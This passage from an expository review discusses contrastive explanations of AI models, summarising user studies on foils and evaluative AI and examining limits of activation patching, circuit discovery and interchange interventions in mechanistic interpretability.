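Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested another of Miller's claims, that contrastive explanations resemble the ones people give. In 100 short biographies of people in five medical professions, annotators marked the words that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, or why that person was a nurse rather than a physician.

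People marked four words on average when the question had a foil and eight when it didn't. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil. But people who were asked with a foil agreed with people who were asked without one about as well as people who answered the same question agreed with each other. Their choices also matched contrastive and plain explanations of three language models about equally well, with agreement scores differing by at most 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively.

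This null result counts against the claim that contrastive explanations of models look more like human ones. It counts less against the claim that people explain by contrast. People marked half as many words when given a foil, as we would expect if they left out what the two professions share. Even when no foil is given, people asked why someone is a nurse may think of other medical jobs, so the plain question may have had an implicit foil.

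The small number of professions may also have limited the effect. When a model had only two possible outputs, positive and negative, its contrastive and plain explanations were almost identical, because evidence for one output was also evidence against the other. Eberle and colleagues expect contrast to be more useful for models that generate text.

Resemblance to human explanations is also not a sign that an explanation is true of the model. The annotators never marked gendered words, but the models' explanations often included them. Leaving those words out would have made the explanations more like the annotators' but less accurate.

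### Anticipating a person's mistake

People usually leave the foil unstated, so a system has to guess it or ask. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a model on laypeople's choices and used its prediction as the foil. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, while the system recommends Pilates. The plain explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates, including that it is low-intensity and usually done indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

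The analysis included 628 participants. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The learning score is the share of the last five they got right, adjusted for how they did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 middle questions | Learning score | Followed the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | – |
| Plain explanation | 0.39 | 58% |
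| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 0.43 | 59% |

People learned more from a contrast with a predicted foil than from a plain explanation (p = 0.02). The difference was 0.08, or a little under half a question out of five. The predicted foil's advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because any exercise on the list was a fairly reasonable choice.

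Using the participant's own answer as the foil did not produce significantly more learning than a plain explanation, and it left participants feeling less competent and less in control than a predicted foil did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because participants in this group received a plain explanation when they had already chosen the recommended exercise, so they saw fewer contrasts.

Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy while the advice was available, and they did not make people less willing to follow bad advice. When the recommendation was wrong, the foil was wrong too, so the explanation compared two poor choices and gave reasons for picking one of them.

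Participants learned about exercise, not about the system. The researchers simulated the AI, which gave the best answer 71.4% of the time. They took its wrong recommendations from their model of laypeople's choices, but the explanations still compared exercises using weights learned from an expert. An explanation of a wrong recommendation therefore could not show how that recommendation was produced. The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen foil can help people learn a task over a short period, but it provides no evidence that a foil helps them understand a model.

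### Evidence for and against each option

Miller has since argued, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), that contrastive explanations can be the wrong kind of help for people making decisions. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster says which decision is right and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, a system that recommends A and explains why A is better than B is like Bluster, because it gives only the reasons that favour its own answer and so persuades people instead of helping them to judge.

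Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, does not have to recommend anything. A tool for diagnosing skin lesions might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three and let the doctor explore them. For basal cell carcinoma, it might list the lesion's position, colour and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. The doctor could also ask for the evidence for and against melanoma, or for a comparison of any two diagnoses.

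This changes the role of the foil, because there may be no output to contrast it with. The doctor chooses both sides of the comparison, and either diagnosis could be correct. Evidence that supports both diagnoses also becomes relevant again, because the doctor wants to know how strong each one is, not just which is stronger. For "barking" and "crying", this would mean showing the contributions to each word separately, and "from" would reappear in both lists.

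Evaluative AI also changes what is being explained, from the program's diagnosis in contrastive explanation to the patient's symptoms. Evidence that it improves decisions therefore doesn't show that people understand the model better.

Two experiments with people reached different results. In Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, 302 participants judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The program scored the evidence *x* (the age of the house, say) for each hypothesis *h* (such as "high") as

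weight of evidence = log [p(*x* | *h*) / p(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. The measure is contrastive because it compares one price range with all the others combined. One group saw the program's recommendation and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no recommendation.

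| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Evidence for every option gave the best judgements overall. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the program was wrong half the time, which favours any method that makes people agree with it less. If the program were right nine times out of ten and people agreed with it at the same rates as before, evidence for every option would prevent about two mistaken agreements per 100 decisions but add about six mistaken rejections, compared with a recommendation. Evidence can also mislead people when there is no recommendation. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured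 a medium price, and every participant in that condition whose explanation the researchers analysed chose "medium", but the price was high.

Kornowicz's preregistered experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no benefit. In it, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could click to see evidence for and against. This group had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without help and 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation, but the differences among the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154). Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence every time. Miller had warned that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too.

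The two designs differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues showed the evidence automatically and offered three options, while Kornowicz made people ask for the evidence and offered two. With only two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so there is less to explore. Neither study tested experts making important decisions, for whom Miller mainly intended the approach.

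### Testing a contrast between internal steps

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether people understand a neural network better when they are shown a contrast between its internal steps. The closest is *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), which concerns programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over coffee from a shop. If the question adds "instead of getting a colleague's card", only two parts remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

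These answers describe steps the program actually took. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers, and that such answers increased trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and a full explanation was sometimes worse than none. People can also feel they understand a program without being able to predict what it will do.

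People may find a language model's steps harder to follow, even when they are written in plain English. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025). Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They did not see contrastive explanations, so we don't know whether these would have helped.

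An experiment on internal steps could use the toy prompt about Dallas, with a model in which researchers have already confirmed the Texas step by intervention. Four groups would see different explanations of similar length:

| | Plain | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Input words | "Dallas" and "capital" both contributed to "Austin" | "Dallas" made the answer "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" |
| Internal steps | The model represented Texas, then found its capital | The model represented Texas rather than California, so it answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" |

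A fifth group would see no explanation. A sixth would see an internal contrast that wrongly describes the model, to check whether people benefit from the content of the contrast and not just from reading about states. Invented cities and states would be better than real ones, because anyone who knows American geography can predict "Austin" without help.

Participants would then make predictions about new prompts without seeing explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, recommends this kind of test for explanations of components and mechanisms, and suggests asking people to propose fixes for errors. Half of the new prompts should be ones the model gets wrong, for example by stopping at the state.

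Some questions should also be about interventions. For example, what will the model answer if a researcher replaces Texas with California inside the network while the prompt still says Dallas? Someone who understood the intermediate step should say "Sacramento", while someone who learned only that "Dallas" matters has reason to say "Austin".

Such an experiment would have to be large if the benefit is as small as the one Yin and Neubig found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 64% to 65.5%, it would need about 16,000 independent judgements in each group, compared with about 1,400 for a rise of five points.

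## Which questions can a contrastive explanation not answer?

Someone who passed such a test would know what difference the Texas step made to the answer, but they might still have questions about the model that a contrast cannot answer.

| Question | Can a contrast answer it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| How does the whole mechanism work? | In part | It leaves out whatever the fact and foil share |
| Why not Q, if Q was impossible? | No | There is no possible case of Q to compare with |
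| Why does the model have this step at all? | Not by comparing activations | The cause lies in training |
| Was the step justified? | No | This depends on a standard as well as on causes |
| Is this *the* explanation? | No | Conflicting accounts can pass the same tests |

### What the fact and foil share

A contrastive explanation is short because it leaves out the causes that both cases share. Miller illustrates this with a diagram in which a full explanation would cover 25 causes and a contrastive one only the few that differ. The shorter explanation is useful to someone who already understands the shared causes, but it leaves out most of the mechanism for someone who doesn't.

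Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the logit difference hardly changed, because their activations were nearly the same on every question.

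If we ask why the model chose Paris on one prompt and a different capital on another, and patch between the two, these neurons drop out of the explanation because their signal is the same in both. Yet without them, the model's preference for the right answer falls by about a quarter. The right letter is sometimes A and sometimes B, and a constant signal can't directly favour both. The neurons must therefore work through later layers, perhaps by strengthening an existing signal for the right letter, but comparing questions can't show how they do this.

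Components shared across tasks may account for much of what a network does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it.

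We can recover some of the shared causes by changing the foil. The relation "capital" drops out when we compare "Austin" with "Sacramento" but reappears when we compare "Austin" with "Houston". If a component does the same thing on every prompt, however, no second prompt will reveal it. We have to remove the component and use the network without it as the foil. Even then, we learn that the component matters but not how it computes its output, which was also the unexplained part of the errors on mathematics problems.

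### Foils the model could not have produced

If a foil is impossible, then by Miller's definition there is no difference to cite, and we should say so. For example, the program that recognises spiders, beetles, bees and flies has no label for wasps. If we answered "why 'bee' rather than 'wasp'?" by describing the wings, we would wrongly imply that some other picture would have produced "wasp".

It is harder to say what a language model could not have produced. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle a model that samples at random can output any of them. A model that always outputs the highest-scoring token may have some tokens it can never choose. Suppose the output vector for "Sacramento" were exactly halfway between two others:

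*w*(Sacramento) = ½ *w*(Austin) + ½ *w*(Houston)

The logit of "Sacramento" would then always be the average of the other two logits, and an average can't be higher than both. No prompt or intervention on the layers could make "Sacramento" the top choice. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some outputs may be unreachable in theory, but cite evidence that real language models seem able to produce every output.

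In practice, foils are more often impossible because of how people set up the model. If someone asks why a chatbot guessed today's weather rather than looking it up, the answer may be that it has no internet access, which we would not find by studying its activations.

A more awkward case is a foil that the model produces only if a researcher overwrites its activations with values that no prompt would give them. Miller's definition allows any intervention, so this foil counts as possible and the explanation gives a cause. But someone who wanted to know what the model might have done on another prompt should be told that no prompt would have led it to produce the foil.

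### Where a step came from

Activation patching can't tell us why the model works out the state at all. The model does so because of the weights it got from training, and all the runs we compare in activation patching use the same weights. To learn why the weights are as they are, we have to compare models.

The easiest models to compare are checkpoints of one model from different points in training. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training on sentences like the one about Mary and John. It began to get them right at around step 3,000. We can compare checkpoints from before and after that step to find out when the ability appeared and which components changed, but not which texts were responsible. Each training step used about 2 million tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2 billion, and all of that text affected the weights. Much earlier texts may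 also have mattered, if they taught the model something it needed before it could learn this task.

To identify the data responsible, we have to change the data. The most direct experiment is to train the model again without the texts we suspect and see whether it still develops a Texas step. The explanation would again be contrastive, but it would compare training sets instead of activations. This requires a new training run for every hypothesis. *Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If we give a training text *z* slightly more weight, the estimated change in a logit difference LD is proportional to

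−∇LD · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(*z*)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly, a text has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that raises LD. If LD compares "Austin" with "Sacramento", we can look for the training texts that led the model to favour "Austin". To study the intermediate step instead, we could replace LD with the activation of the "Texas" feature.

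In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. These functions describe a small change to a model that has already finished training, so they are only a rough guide to what would have happened if the model had never been trained on a given text.

### A cause is not a justification

Miller introduces explanation as "a justification or reason for a belief or action", but then defines it only in terms of causes. A cause can explain a step that has no justification. In the experiment on biographies, gender helped to explain why the model chose "paralegal" rather than "attorney", but gender was a bad reason for that choice.

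A step can be unjustified even when the answer is right. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Worcester is". It identifies the state as Massachusetts, looks up the largest city instead of the capital, and answers "Boston". The model answered "Boston" rather than "Los Angeles" because it represented Massachusetts rather than California, but this explanation doesn't show that the answer is right only because Boston is both the capital and the largest city. On the Dallas prompt, the same method would give "Houston".

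We have to know whether Worcester is in Massachusetts to judge the first step, and what the question asked for and whether the method reliably provides it to judge the second. We can't learn any of this just from the fact that a step made a difference to one answer. A contrastive explanation can still be useful because it identifies the step we need to judge.

### When several explanations fit

When we explain an answer by the model's internal steps, we assume that we know what those steps are. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests single out one account of the steps. The researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for every explanation that passed the tests.

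Eighty-five circuits could each compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A search in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms, found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every interchange intervention.

These explanations can disagree about what made the difference. Two ways to compute XOR are

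(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Suppose A is 1 and B is 0, and we ask why the output is 1 rather than 0. The first formula has two intermediate causes: "A or B" is 1 rather than 0, and "A and B" is 0 rather than 1. The second has only one, which is that "A and not B" is 1 rather than 0. The causes among the inputs are the same for both formulas, but the intermediate causes differ.

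The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, so language models, which learn many tasks, might also have fewer alternatives.

Even so, researchers have found alternatives in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and penalised the search for reusing connections already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. They conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task rather than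 one.

However, a circuit that succeeds on its own may not perform the task in the intact model. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, even though most of the second circuit remained. The two circuits are therefore not simply independent mechanisms. Circuits that look different may also be partial views of the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying.

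Small groups of neurons raise the same problem. Yavuz gave a model a two-step riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. The model answered "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tried similar riddles on three small models and tested every subset of the 12 neurons. The whole group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to reverse it. So even if certain neurons can turn "Scar" into "Simba", other neurons may be able to do the same.

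An explanation may also depend on the details of the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit has different interpretations at different levels of detail, and these need not conflict. But the explanations of the XOR network do conflict, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail in advance.

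Further interventions can also rule out some candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of overdetermination, in which either of two neurons is enough to produce the output. A circuit with only one of them also gives the right outputs, so the smallest circuit may not be the correct explanation. Switching off that neuron breaks the small circuit but not the full network, which rules the small circuit out.

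### What a swap holds fixed

Before an interchange intervention, researchers must decide which part of the activations represents the step they want to replace. They often train a program to find new coordinates for the activations, in which one or a few numbers represent the step. They then swap those numbers between two runs and convert the result back into activations.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the coordinates can be any reversible function of the activations, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can pass this test on any network that solves the task. Passing is then almost no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. In their experiments, even language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, got perfect scores on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

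The usual solution is to allow only linear coordinates, which are weighted sums of the activations. This restriction has some support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly.

But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that linear coordinates can mislead too. Here is a simplified version of its argument. Suppose a model represents the gender of a sentence's subject as *g*, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The model chooses the verb using only a separate number *n*, with "is" if *n* is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for both.

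Now we describe the same state with *g* and a new coordinate,

*d* = *n* − *g*

For "man", *d* is −1 − (−1) = 0. If we replace the man's *g* with the woman's and keep *d* at 0, then *n* = *d* + *g* = 1, and the model switches from "is" to "are". The subject's gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, but this result comes entirely from our choice to hold *d* fixed. If we had held *n* fixed instead, the model would still have chosen "is".

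Sutter, Yao and colleagues found coordinates with this effect in a version of Pythia with a billion parameters. That explanation is implausible, but they also found a more plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answers "91" when asked for 27 + 64, which requires carrying a 1. When they swapped in a value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, the answer tended to become "81", as it should if the model has a variable for the carried 1. Yet when they deleted the two directions that contained this supposed variable, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the network may have compensated, but the model could evidently add without those two directions.

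### States the model never reaches

Swapping part of a state can also create a combination that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural states fill a disc, combining one point's horizontal position with another's vertical position can give a point outside the disc. They found that several common intervention methods produce unnatural states.

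An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. In one example, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first unit or the second, but never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B moves both to class A. One activates the first unit, as a natural input might. The other activates only the third, so the network reaches the expected result through a mechanism it never normally uses.

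This matters if the claim is about how the network normally distinguishes the classes. The experiment shows only that adding the difference can change the class.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models that were inactive on all their test prompts. They then intervened on the models and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. The distance between the altered state and the nearest natural one poorly predicted this dependence. On a task about "he" and "she", it was worse than guessing, because interventions that worked through a hidden pathway were often closer to natural states than those that didn't.

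A better method was to force later neurons back into their normal range and see whether the effect disappeared. This worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside that range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed within it and only the combination of their values was unusual.

Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen prevented a search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, and about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended on such neurons. Misleading successes may therefore be rare in ordinary patching, but they are a serious risk when a program searches for any intervention that works.

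### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues note a pragmatic reply to these problems, which is that we could accept several explanations if each lets us predict and control the model. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended trained coordinates partly on these grounds. This is reasonable for a developer who only wants to change an answer, but less helpful for someone who wants to know why the model gave it. In the example with "man" and "woman", we can control the verb by swapping *g*, but gender had nothing to do with the model's choice.

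A second reply is to test explanations on new cases, which does catch some false ones. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear coordinates, for example, mostly failed on names that had not appeared in training. But new examples of the same kind may not be enough. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), networks learned a task in which they could use either the shapes of digits or their colours. They made no errors on new images like those in training, which could have suggested that they used shape. But they had learned to use colour, so the shape explanation was wrong half the time when the researchers changed only a digit's shape or only its colour. A good test therefore includes interventions that the researchers did not use to find the explanation.

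A third reply, from the philosophy of science, is to compare explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, meaning properties that reliably indicate truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach. No list of virtues can guarantee that an explanation is correct, but other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that has more of them. This will sometimes help, but simplicity, an obvious candidate, did not single out one explanation of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different account just because it involves one more node.

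We can avoid part of the problem by claiming only what the remaining accounts agree on. Both formulas for XOR imply that the output would have been 0 if A had been 0, so we can make that claim without knowing which formula the network uses. To make a claim about an intermediate gate, we first need a further intervention that rules out one of the formulas.
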